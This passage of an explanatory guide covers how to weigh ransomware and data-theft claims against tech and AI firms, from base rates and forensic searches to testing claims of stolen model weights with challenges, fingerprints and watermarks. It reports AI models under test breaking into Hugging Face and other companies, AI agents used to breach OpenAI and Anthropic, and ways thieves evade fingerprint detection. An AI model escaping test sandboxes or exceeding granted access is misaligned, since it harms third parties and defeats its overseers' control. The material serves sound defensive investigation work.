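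The references to Ingrasys are a slightly better clue. INC Ransom says it has bills of materials, design files and test documents, which a manufacturer would need from Nvidia. But Nvidia's own copies would mention its suppliers too. INC Ransom denies any link to the earlier incidents involving a partner, according to InternetUA's *Хакери заявили про крадіжку 650 ГБ даних NVIDIA* (2026). It would have reason to deny a link even if there were one, since files stolen directly from Nvidia are worth more than second-hand files. A supplier looks like the more probable source, though 25 images are too few to settle it. File paths, usernames and the names of the computers that last saved each document would be much more informative, but screenshots usually don't show them.

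### How far a group's record should shift belief

An analyst who knew how often such claims prove true could start from that rate (the base rate) and adjust it for the evidence in each case. Good figures are hard to find. SecurityWeek says claims on BreachForums turn out to be false or exaggerated "in many cases", but gives no number.

In May 2026, when The Gentlemen's leak site listed 412 victims, Check Point Research searched public malware collections for copies of the group's ransomware and could identify 29 separate attacks. That is equal to about 7 per cent of the listings, but it doesn't measure how many of the listings were true. Most victims never upload the malware they find, and a thief who only copies files may leave no ransomware behind. Some of the 29 victims may also have paid, in which case the group probably never listed them.

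Ransom payments also distort any base rate calculated from a leak site. A company that knows the theft was serious may pay before the group lists its name, while a company whose attackers have nothing has no reason to pay. Weak claims may therefore make up a larger share of the public list than of the claims the group makes in private.

A useful study would also have to separate several meanings of "true". The GeForce NOW data was real and recent but came from a partner. The OpenAI logins were real but old, and they came from users' devices. The base rate would be high if both kinds of claim counted as true, and much lower if only new thefts from the named company's own systems did. An analyst who borrows a base rate from a study therefore has to know which definition the study used.

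An investigator can work out how much the starting point matters even without a reliable rate. The percentages in this example are invented, and the claim is that a group holds newly stolen data about the company it has named. Suppose that 40 per cent of groups with such data would at first list the victim without a sample, and that 80 per cent of groups without it would do so. A listing without a sample then halves the odds that the claim is true. Suppose also that the deadline passes and nothing appears, which would happen in 30 per cent of the true cases and 90 per cent of the false ones. This divides the remaining odds by three.

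| Share of the group's claims that are true | Probability after an empty listing | Probability after a deadline with no release |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 4% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 80% | 67% | 40% |

If a group usually told the truth, the chance of a real theft would still be 40 per cent after the deadline had passed in silence, compared with only 11 per cent on the first day for a group that usually lied. The same empty page therefore justifies more concern when it comes from a more truthful group, so analysts' complaints about The Gentlemen's record are useful even without a precise number. For a company the size of Nvidia, an 11 per cent chance is still ample reason to search its systems.

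A good sample can outweigh all of this. The 30 matches in the OpenAI case were so unlikely under any other explanation that an analyst's earlier opinion of emirking hardly matters.

### How one post can look like several sources

Services such as Ransomware.live watch leak sites and record new entries. These records are useful because claimants edit and delete their posts, as happened with emirking's offer. But a tracker's entry only confirms that the group posted something, and a news article that cites the tracker is no more independent than one that cites the leak site.

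People often word a claim more firmly as they repeat it. On the day The Gentlemen listed Nvidia, a widely shared post on X said the company had "reportedly been HACKED", though it also said there were no stolen files to see. *The Gentlemen may have been targeting companies in Nvidia's supply chain* (Mark, 2026), an article on an investment blog, reproduced the post the same day. "Reportedly" suggests that someone had looked into the matter, but the only report was the group's own listing.

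The INC Ransom claim went through a similar process. The headline of Naprys (2026), *NVIDIA Hit with a massive 650GB data theft claim by INC Ransom*, called it a claim. A day later, the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach*, called it a breach, and the word "another" suggested that earlier incidents were breaches of Nvidia too. The same headline added that Nvidia's bosses "apparently aren't that bothered". This resembles INC Ransom's complaint, relayed by InternetUA, that most of the Nvidia representatives it contacted had shown no interest in talking. If the remark came from that complaint, the headline repeated as news a line meant to embarrass the victim.

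Readers can also lose track of who reported a claim first. InternetUA took its story from the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which had taken it from Cybernews. Faisal credits the first report to the site Neowin on 4 December, but Naprys had published at Cybernews on 3 December. To count the independent sources, an analyst has to trace each article back to someone who has examined the files. Jurgutytė is the only such person named in these accounts of the INC Ransom claim.

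Small sites can give readers a misleading first impression and then correct it where fewer people will look. Botcrawl's *NVIDIA Data Breach Exposes Confidential Corporate Files and Internal Documentation* covered another forum seller's claim to have Nvidia documents. Botcrawl admitted in the text that no other outlet or analyst had acknowledged the post and that the files might come from the 2022 theft. After examining the samples and their metadata, it concluded that the leak was very probably fake or recycled. Anyone who had read only the first headline would have believed there was a breach.

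Tallies of a group's past claims can also mislead. Ransomware.live counted 1,100-odd victims claimed by The Gentlemen, but Matthews warns that these are not confirmed breaches. Velasco, writing a day later, attributes "well over 1,000" victims to the group's malware. If claims are counted as victims, a group can inflate its record just by making more claims, which makes its next claim look more credible.

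Repetition can make denials look stronger in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Was Not Breached, Say Researchers* relied entirely on KELA's analysis, so it added no independent evidence. After press reports of emirking's offer, the University of Oxford passed on a statement from OpenAI to staff and students who used ChatGPT, in its *Guidance on recently reported alleged OpenAI data breach*. OpenAI had written that it had "not seen any evidence" of a connection to a compromise of its systems. The university told its users that there wasn't any evidence of a compromise, which is a stronger claim.

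## Searching the company's own systems for signs of theft

KELA traced emirking's 30 sample logins to infected devices, but it couldn't search OpenAI's systems for an intruder. Only the affected company can do that, because it controls its access logs, databases and build machines. Where it searches first depends on whether it has learned of a poisoned package or of someone offering its data.

### Looking for a poisoned package

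Investigators start with the package's name, its malicious versions and the exposure window. A project's lock file lists the versions the project uses now, but someone may have updated the file since the attack, so investigators have to search its history too. Package caches may still hold the malicious file. Many companies also run an internal copy of a public registry, whose request log can show which machines downloaded the package. Investigators have to search Docker and other container images separately, because an old image can bring the malware back whenever a server starts from it. For a project without a lock file, the build log may be the only record of which version was installed.

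The next step is to search for indicators of compromise. At the end of March 2026, an attacker poisoned axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to make web requests. The malware left different traces on each operating system. Hartman lists a file in a cache folder on Macs, a program called wt.exe on Windows and a script called ld.py on Linux. A company that searched only its Linux servers could have missed an infection on a developer's Mac.

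Investigators then check the cloud accounts that any stolen credentials could open. Hartman recommends looking for unfamiliar users who request lists of permissions, virtual machines and stored files, since a new intruder needs to find out what is there. The searches have to cover every cloud provider the company uses. Wiz's account of TeamPCP concentrates on Amazon's cloud, but Hartman cites the security firm Flare's finding that 61 per cent of the servers the group compromised were on Microsoft's Azure and 36 per cent on Amazon's.

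### Looking for the records on offer

If a claimant has posted a sample, investigators look up its records in the company's databases. Even a perfect match doesn't show which copy the thief took, because customer records usually exist in several places, such as the live database, its backups, a version for analysts and perhaps a file once sent to a supplier. Small differences between the copies can identify the source. For example, if only the analysts' version leaves out phone numbers and the sample has none, investigators would start there.

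An outsider can use the newest record in a sample to find the earliest possible date of the theft. The company can often find the latest possible date too, because it knows when older records changed. Suppose the sample includes a customer who joined on 20 May and the old email address of another customer, who replaced it on 3 June. If the sample comes from a single copy, somebody made that copy between those dates, so investigators only need to read two weeks of logs.

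They then list every person, program and supplier able to read that copy during those two weeks, and check what each one read. If a support worker's account normally opens 50 customer records a day but opened 400,000 one night, that would be an obvious lead.

Outbound traffic is a good check on claims of very large thefts. The 4 terabytes in the Mercor claim would take nearly nine hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and few companies regularly send that much to an unfamiliar address. But a thief with a stolen cloud key can download files directly from the cloud provider, without the traffic crossing the company's own network. Investigators then need the provider's records, and sometimes the first clue is an unusually high bill. Stolen credentials are much harder to detect from the volume of data sent, because a file of passwords and keys may be only a few kilobytes.

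### Preserving evidence and hiring outsiders

NIST, the American standards institute, revised its incident-response guidance in April 2025. In the new version, SP 800-61 Revision 3, it asks organisations to preserve the integrity and provenance of the data they collect and of their record of what investigators did. In practice, investigators copy a machine's disk and memory before anyone cleans it, compute a fingerprint of each copy so they can detect later changes, and write down who handled each copy.

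In 2020, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in four other countries published the advisory *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*, which warns against common mistakes such as losing the logs and repairing affected systems before anyone has saved the data on them. On the first day, therefore, somebody should turn off the automatic deletion of old logs and copy the logs to an account that the intruder's stolen credentials can't open.

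The evidence is itself sensitive. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the safeguards on commercial AI models couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own hardware to rebuild a timeline of about 17,600 logged events. This kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, on the company's systems.

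Hugging Face found that the intruding agent had gained enough control to change private source code, but saw no sign that it had altered any public models or datasets. A company can reliably detect alterations if it has older copies to compare with the current files. Copying is harder to rule out because it leaves the original unchanged, so investigators have to rely on logs and other traces.

Companies hire outside forensic firms partly because those firms may have dealt with the same attacker in other cases. An outside firm also has less reason to protect whoever let the attacker in by mistake, although the company still pays its bill. After the March attack on LiteLLM, its maker BerriAI stopped publishing new versions while the forensic firm Mandiant led an audit of the old ones. Hartman reports that the auditors compared every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the project's source repository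 and found no more malicious versions. They compared SHA-256 hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if a single character of a file changes. This is a strong test for packages altered after they left the repository, but it could not have caught malicious code in the repository itself, because the two copies would still have matched.

In the United States, a company's lawyers often hire the forensic firm, hoping to keep its report out of later lawsuits. But in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report on the bank's breach to customers who were suing it.

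### What "no evidence of" a theft is worth

A company that has found "no evidence of" a theft has, at best, searched and found nothing. How reassuring that is depends on the search's catch rate, the chance that it would have found a theft if there had been one.

Suppose 1,000 companies face breach claims and 500 of them have had data stolen. Each runs a search that catches 60 per cent of thefts and never raises a false alarm. The searches find 300 thefts, and the other 700 companies find nothing, though 200 of them have had data stolen. For a company that finds nothing, the probability of a theft therefore falls from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent. If the searches caught 95 per cent of thefts, only 25 of the 525 companies that found nothing would have had data stolen, or about 5 per cent.

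If *p* is the probability of a theft before the search and *c* is the catch rate, the probability of a theft after the search finds nothing is *p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*).

| Probability before the search | After a search that catches 30% | After one that catches 60% | After one that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 5% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 17% |

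If a quick search would catch only 30 per cent of thefts, finding nothing hardly lowers the probability that one occurred. If the claimant has already posted a convincing sample, there is still a real chance of a theft even when an excellent search finds nothing.

A second search helps if it can catch what the first one missed. Two independent searches that each catch 60 per cent of thefts would together catch 84 per cent. If the chance of a theft was even beforehand and both searches found nothing, it would fall to about 14 per cent. A second forensic firm reading the same incomplete logs would add much less, since it can't find activity that was never logged.

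A company that is still searching has no result to put into this calculation. Databricks, which sells software for storing data and building AI models, was in that position in spring 2026 after an allegation linked it to the TeamPCP campaign. The allegation was still unverified on 1 April, when Hartman listed Databricks among the claimed victims that had not confirmed a breach. The company was still investigating internally and had issued no official statement, so the public did not know what it had checked or found. The investigation alone was weak evidence of a breach, because a careful company would also investigate a false claim.

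### Why searches miss thefts

GitHub, where many companies build their software, deletes build logs after 90 days unless the customer changes the setting. Under that default, if a build ran the poisoned version of Trivy on 19 March 2026, GitHub would have deleted its log by 17 June. CloudSEK published its list of exposed companies in August, so a company that first heard of the problem from that list might no longer have had that log to search. In 2021, the White House told American federal agencies to keep most logs readily accessible for a year and in storage for another 18 months.

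Some systems don't record the events that would show a theft. Amazon's cloud storage logs changes to its settings by default, but customers have to turn on and pay for a record of who read each file. Without that record, investigators may be able to show that a thief had permission to read a million files but not whether the thief opened any.

Stolen logins cause a different problem, because the logs may be complete but look normal. Hartman notes that the intruder at Mercor reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service that employees use to connect to a company's private network. Such an intruder looks much like an employee working from home. The credential itself may have been stolen from someone's personal laptop, which the company doesn't monitor and may have no right to examine.

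A company often can't search its suppliers' systems either. In 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had shared with only a few partners, through a supplier's systems. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems. That finding is evidence about Anthropic's systems, where the company presumably has good logs, but it does not show what the outsiders did at the supplier.

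Together, these gaps can cause a search to miss many thefts. Suppose a company's logs cover 80 per cent of the period in question and 90 per cent of the relevant systems, and its analysts would recognise 80 per cent of the thefts that appear in the logs. If the gaps are independent, the company would detect 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 58 per cent, of thefts.

A large search can also miss incidents because it leaves out the relevant records. After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of its own models' security tests. The Deep View, a newsletter, reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into other companies. Rigsby, in *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*, describes a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found months later in sessions the review had missed. Stan (2026),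 in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that by September the search had grown to about 481 million transcripts and the total was four cases. The first review therefore caught three of the four known cases, or 75 per cent, and its true catch rate would be lower if any cases remain undiscovered.

None of the three companies in the original disclosure had detected the intrusions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) also reported. Before Anthropic told them, all three could honestly have said they had no evidence of a break-in.

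### Hacktron's numbered proof at OpenAI

Some claimants want the company to check their claim and make it easy to do so. On 25 July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's internal code. According to *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), which they published on 13 September, they first took over OpenAI's help forum through a flaw in how it processed uploaded images. The forum runs on software from another company, Discourse. A weakness in OpenAI's login system then let them enter several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Through one employee's Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they could reach the company's code on GitHub.

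The researchers proved their access by opening pull request 1186742, a proposed code change, in OpenAI's main internal repository. OpenAI could look up that number in seconds, but it would have had to work out whether a screenshot was genuine. They say they chose this method to avoid learning anything sensitive.

Their published timeline gives OpenAI a series of events to find in its logs:

| Hacktron's record for 25 July (UTC) | Where an investigator could check it |
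|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00: control of the forum | Server logs at Discourse, which hosts the forum |
| 13:30–15:30: entry to employees' accounts | Records of logins and sessions at OpenAI |
| 13:30–15:30: pull request 1186742 | GitHub's record of the account and session that opened it |
| About 15:30: all testing stops | The same sessions, which should show no later activity |

An investigator can trace the pull request to the session that created it and list everything else that session did. If the logs show an action that the researchers left out, either their record is incomplete or someone else was also in the system. If the researchers list an action that the logs don't show, the company has found a gap in its logging. The company can also use a full record to estimate a rough catch rate. If a researcher listed 40 actions and the company could find only 30, its logs would probably miss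 about a quarter of what a similar thief did.

OpenAI did not dispute the access. At 22:49 UTC the same day, about 14 hours after the first report, it told Hacktron that it had fixed the problem. It also revoked the affected login tokens and sessions, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). On 1 September it paid the researchers $6,500 but objected to part of their work. Its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded the forum, and OpenAI said the award did not cover "the actions against Discourse". The Hacker News (2026) describes the episode as security research rather than a real-world attack.

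OpenAI also needed to know whether anyone had used the same route earlier. rootxharsh and colleagues say that before the fix, an attacker could have taken over the account of anyone who logged in to the forum. The developers of the image-processing library had changed the faulty code the previous year, so another attacker could have found the flaw by studying that change. Hacktron's record would help because it shows what such an attack looks like in the logs, but investigators would have to search months of entries instead of one day's.

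### Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about the record

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. The Washington Post reported the claim on 26 October after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, writes that the agents got in through other companies' business software and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

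Anthropic confirmed the access but said it covered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. The most detailed account of its reply is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's article. Anthropic acknowledged those systems held some business contacts and basic user account records. It denied that the researchers had reached customers' conversations with its models, the models' code or their weights. It switched off the affected software until the supplier had confirmed a fix, and informed federal officials.

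The two companies' accounts of the break-in also differ. Cathedral says its agents found a way in within 12 hours, while Anthropic says Cathedral spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to suppliers' tools. Both could be true if Cathedral counted the 12 hours from when it turned to those tools.

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking some of the bounty programme's rules and of not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. That does not answer the accusation, because a researcher could read very little and still leave some actions out of a report. Anthropic presumably based the accusation on a comparison with its own logs. An outside expert could judge the accusation from a list of the log entries missing from Cathedral's report.

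*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before the report arrived, and that the company cut off access "the same day". This shows that the monitoring could detect at least part of such an attack, but it's unclear how large a part, and whether "the same day" means the day of the first alert or of the report.

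Anthropic also said it had "no evidence" that anyone besides Cathedral had exploited the flaws. Some of the records needed to check this may belong to the software suppliers, in which case the chance of detecting other attackers depends on the suppliers' logging as well as Anthropic's. Neither company has publicly named the suppliers. Cathedral says it notified them, but their other customers can't search for the same attack until someone tells them which product to check.

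Anthropic's denial about model weights and customer conversations is more convincing. Cathedral sells security services and was arguing that its findings should alarm American companies, so it had strong reason to mention weights or conversations if it had reached them. The published descriptions of its draft mention neither. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. He still considered what Cathedral did reach serious, and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

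## Claims about stolen model weights, source code and training data

A company can't rotate stolen model weights as it would a credential, or recall the copies that a thief passes to others. Source code and training methods stay valuable partly because competitors haven't seen them, and nobody can make a competitor forget what it has seen.

SecurityWeek warned in 2024 that a thief could take and misuse weights without anyone knowing. A breach claim may therefore be the company's first sign of a theft, and the company has to find out whether the claimant has the weights and which version.

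Claims that training methods were stolen are the hardest to test. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowledge of these methods is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A few lines of code or a brief conversation can be enough to give it away. The company can check whether a claimant knows private details, such as which experiments failed. But a rival that uses the same method may have discovered it independently.

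### Source code and training data

Most companies keep their code in Git, a system that records each set of changes as a commit. Git calculates a commit's identifier from the files, the author, the time and the identifier of the previous commit, so a claimant can't invent one that fits the company's history. The company can look up a real identifier in seconds. But an identifier alone is weak evidence of stolen code, because identifiers often appear in build logs and bug reports.

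Files are better evidence. Git stores a hash for every version of every file, so the company can hash a file from the sample and see when that version was in use. Suppose one file matches the version used from 3 to 20 March and another matches the version used from 11 March to 2 April. If the claimant copied both at once, they did so between 11 and 20 March. A copy of the whole repository with its history can narrow the time to minutes if the company's programmers commit changes often. Investigators have to move quickly to see who made the copy, since GitHub keeps its records of such downloads for only seven days unless the customer exports them.

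A matching file proves little if it is also public, and AI companies' repositories contain a lot of open-source code. A file that doesn't match may still be a genuine one with small edits, so investigators should compare the text too. Once they know which version the thief has, they can search it for credentials to revoke and security weaknesses to fix first.

Much training data comes from public web pages, so a sample of those pages doesn't prove theft. A sample is stronger evidence if it reflects the company's own choices about which pages to keep and how to order them, or includes labels its workers added. The company can also plant a few invented records in its data and give each supplier a different set. If one of these records appears in a sample, the company knows whose copy leaked. This would be useful in cases like Mercor's, where the thief took data from a supplier.

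Some accusers claim that another developer trained a model on the stolen data. Membership inference tests look for signs of this, such as the model predicting a text unusually well. A negative result is weak evidence that the developer did not use the data, because disguising the data can defeat the tests. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) reports that on one set of scientific papers, a common test scored a perfect 1.000 after ordinary training but only 0.050 after the strongest attempt to disguise the data.

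### Asking for random parts of the weights

A company can test a claim of stolen weights by picking random positions in the weights file and asking the claimant for the numbers stored there. If each request covers enough numbers that nobody could guess them, a claimant who lacks that part of the file will fail. This test is much harder to fake than a screenshot of a folder of model files, which a claimant can fake in a few minutes.

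A claimant who holds a share *s* of the file passes *n* independent challenges with probability *s*ⁿ. A claimant with half the file has a (1/2)¹⁰ chance of passing ten, or about one in a thousand.

| Share of the file held | Passes 10 challenges | Passes 100 | Passes 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically never | Practically never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |

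Ten challenges are not enough to tell a nearly complete copy from a complete one. But the company can send 500 positions in one message, so a stricter test takes little extra effort.

If the company built its model from a public one, some weights may have barely changed, and a claimant could copy those from the public file. The company should ask for weights at positions where the two models clearly differ.

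Quantisation, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model takes up less space, changes their exact values. A thief with a quantised copy would fail a test that required perfect matches, so the company should check whether the copy's answers are close to those of its own model.

Passing the challenge doesn't show how the claimant got the file, or even that they have a copy. They may be forwarding the questions to someone who does, or they may still have access to the company's systems and be looking up the answers there. If they are looking up the answers, the company's logs might show someone reading those exact positions soon after it sent the questions. The challenge also can't show how many other copies exist, or whether a claimant who promises to delete the file has done so.

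### The miqu leak

Around January 28, 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. VentureBeat reports that an anonymous user posted a link on the message board 4chan the same day. Nobody had to challenge a claimant in this case, because the whole model was public.

The model's page, *miqu 70b*, listed Mistral's prompt format, the layout in which the model expects instructions. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Dataconomy (2024) reports that the model's phrasing was identical to Mistral Medium's, even in Russian. Mistral offered Mistral Medium only as an online service, so nobody outside the company should have had its weights.

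Anyone could have copied the prompt format or chosen the name as a joke. The matching answers were stronger evidence, but a model trained on Mistral Medium's outputs might also have picked up its phrasing. Other users examined the file itself and found signs of a different origin. One wrote in *Arch speculations*, a Hugging Face discussion, that the model's design and its method of splitting text looked like those of Meta's Llama 2, and saw no obvious connection to Mistral.

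Both groups were right. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2.

Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* describes his joking suggestion to the uploader, *Might consider attribution*, which became the title of a discussion on the model's page. One user there noted that people had already converted the weights back to a higher precision several times. Another developer made a larger model, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, by stacking overlapping blocks of the leaked model's layers. Removing the original upload would not have removed these copies.

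Within about three days, Mistral had explained what the model was, roughly how it had leaked and that it was old. The company could be relaxed because it had newer models, but a lab whose best model had leaked would have had far more to lose.

Mensch did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer. A developer can trace a copy to a customer by giving each one a copy with a different hidden mark. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) proposes marks for models with several licensees. If a marked copy appears online, the developer knows whose copy it was, but not whether that customer leaked it or had it stolen.

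### Comparing the weights of two models

If the suspect model's weights are available, a developer can compare them with its own. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs each unit in one model's neural network with the most similar unit in the other's and checks whether their positions agree. The order of the units is arbitrary and training starts from random numbers, so if two models were trained separately, similar units would be in the same positions only by chance. A model made by fine-tuning another (training it further) normally keeps the original model's order.

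Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The p-value, the chance of so strong a match between unrelated models, was too small for the computer to represent. The test still worked on a model that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It also linked miqu to Llama 2, but not two other models of the same size. This supports Mensch's account of how Mistral made the model, but only a comparison with Mistral's own file could show that Mistral did the retraining.

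A thief can defeat the basic test by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to find the units even after shuffling. Unlike the basic test, it does not give guaranteed p-values, but in their experiments it separated related from unrelated pairs of models, even after they had retrained individual layers from scratch.

Without such a test, a similarity score is hard to interpret. In July 2025, an anonymous author accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the evidence included a correlation of 0.927 between parts of the two models and an Alibaba copyright notice left in Huawei's code. Huawei's lab denied the accusation the next day and said it had not trained its model from another manufacturer's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of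 its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

To judge the correlation, a reader would need to know how often unrelated models score that highly. The notice suggests that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but it doesn't show that Huawei used Alibaba's weights. The research group EleutherAI made a similar point about the Chinese company 01.AI, whose model had a design like Llama's. The group said the model's component names were chosen for compatibility and did not show that 01.AI had used Llama in training.

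Developers can also plant a watermark in the weights before release. *SEAL* (2025) describes one that hides a string of bits. After attempts to remove it, including fine-tuning and quantisation, an average of 0.95 per cent of the bits were wrong. That error rate is easily low enough to identify the model, because an unrelated model would match only about half the bits by chance. If the string were 64 bits long, an unrelated model would have about a 4 in 100 trillion chance of matching at least 60. The watermark identifies the model's owner, but it may not distinguish a stolen copy from a licensed one, because both may contain the same bits.

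### When outsiders can only query the model

Someone who has stolen a model may keep the file private and sell access to it. The developer can then only ask the model questions and check its answers for a fingerprint, a pattern that distinguishes the developer's model and its descendants from other models. Fingerprints can arise naturally in training or be planted, so researchers often use "fingerprint" and "watermark" interchangeably.

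*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the order of the training data as a natural fingerprint. Models remember texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. The developer measures how well the suspect model predicts each text in a large random sample of the developer's training data. If the model predicts the later texts better, it probably came from the developer's training run. An unrelated model should show no such trend if the developer shuffled the texts before training.

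The method gave p-values of at most one in 100 million for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. Three of those six had become much worse at predicting text, so hiding the theft this way would have ruined much of what the thief had stolen. But the test can require a lot of querying. Kuditipudi and colleagues used about 100,000 tokens of queries for one family of models and 5 million for another. The developer must also have kept a record of the order of its training data.

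Another approach uses questions designed to make a copied model give a particular answer. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports an average score of 0.9861, which means that a randomly chosen derived model would score higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one about 98.6 per cent of the time. A company searching widely would still need a very low false-alarm rate. If it tested 1,000 online models, two of them stolen, and the test caught both but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would have 12 flagged models, ten of which were not stolen.

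Fine-tuning can erase or weaken many planted fingerprints. *KinGuard* (2026) found that brief ordinary fine-tuning completely erased one earlier fingerprint and made another unreliable. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested a watermark in a model's writing, with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The test detected 70 per cent of marked cases after 300 steps of fine-tuning but only 37 per cent after 1,500. If the chance that a model was stolen was 50 per cent before the test, finding no watermark after 1,500 steps would lower it only to 40 per cent.

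Quantisation damages some fingerprints less. *FPEdit* (2025) reports near-perfect detection after quantisation, although merging the model with an unmarked one weakened detection. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) shows why a fingerprint should accept several answers. In one case, an answer that had accounted for nearly 40 per cent of successful detections disappeared after quantisation, but another answer became common enough to replace it.

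*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) had the best results. Its method uses patterns in how a model organises its writing on certain subjects, and it identified the model in all 57 cases without a false alarm. Even if the cases were independent, that result would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 95 per cent. More importantly, these patterns survived distillation, so finding them would not prove that anyone had copied the weights.

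### Telling copied weights from distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can also distill a company's model without access to its weights, by sending it a huge number of questions and training on the answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so Anthropic could not have found the whole campaign just by looking for a few very busy accounts. In September, three American security agencies named those companies and three others, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in an advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*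 reports that the advisory listed the models each company had targeted. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, according to TechRadar.

Headlines often call distillation theft. The OECD incident database entry *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026) and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) are both about distillation. Distillation may well break a company's terms of service and lose it a lot of business, but a reader of these headlines could easily conclude that someone had taken the model itself.

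| | Copied weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the other party obtains | The model file | A large collection of the model's answers |
| Where the developer looks | Records of file access and large transfers | Accounts, payments and query logs |
| What a comparison of weights shows | A match | No match, if the new model had its own random start |
| What the developer can still do | Close the route the thief used | Block the accounts and limit further collection |

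Zhu and colleagues' test is especially useful here because it treats a distilled model as independent. If a suspect model behaves like the developer's but its weights don't match, distillation is a good explanation. If the weights are unavailable, the developer may be unable to tell distillation from theft, and should say that the model resembles its own without claiming that the weights were stolen.

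### Detecting theft and telling the public

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND proposed five security levels for model weights in 2024. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes SL1, the lowest level, as protection against amateurs and SL3 as protection against more advanced criminal groups or insiders. A company at SL5 should be able to resist a government that has made it a priority target. The levels describe which attackers a company could probably stop. They don't measure how likely it is to notice a successful theft, so a company can't use its level as the probability that a search would find evidence of a real theft.

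Protecting weights still depends partly on detecting theft. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. Because the files are so large, such a limit gives the company far longer to notice a theft. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each would take a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed. A thief who first quantised the weights to half a byte each would halve the time. The limit also would not protect copies kept elsewhere, and some researchers still have weights on their laptops, according to the FAR.AI talk.

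Google DeepMind tied its security targets to RAND's levels in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. There is still no ready-made standard for the highest level. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a group called the SL5 Task Force that is trying to write one that AI companies could adopt.

A lab can commit to looking for theft without promising to announce it, and it is unclear whether any leading lab has promised to tell the public if someone steals its weights. Mistral confirmed the miqu leak after the model was online and thousands of people could examine it. A lab that discovered a theft in its own logs could keep quiet much more easily, even if it had to inform a regulator. A useful promise would therefore cover thefts that nobody outside the lab has noticed and set a deadline for announcing them.

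## Acting before the facts are settled: credentials, certificates and ransom demands

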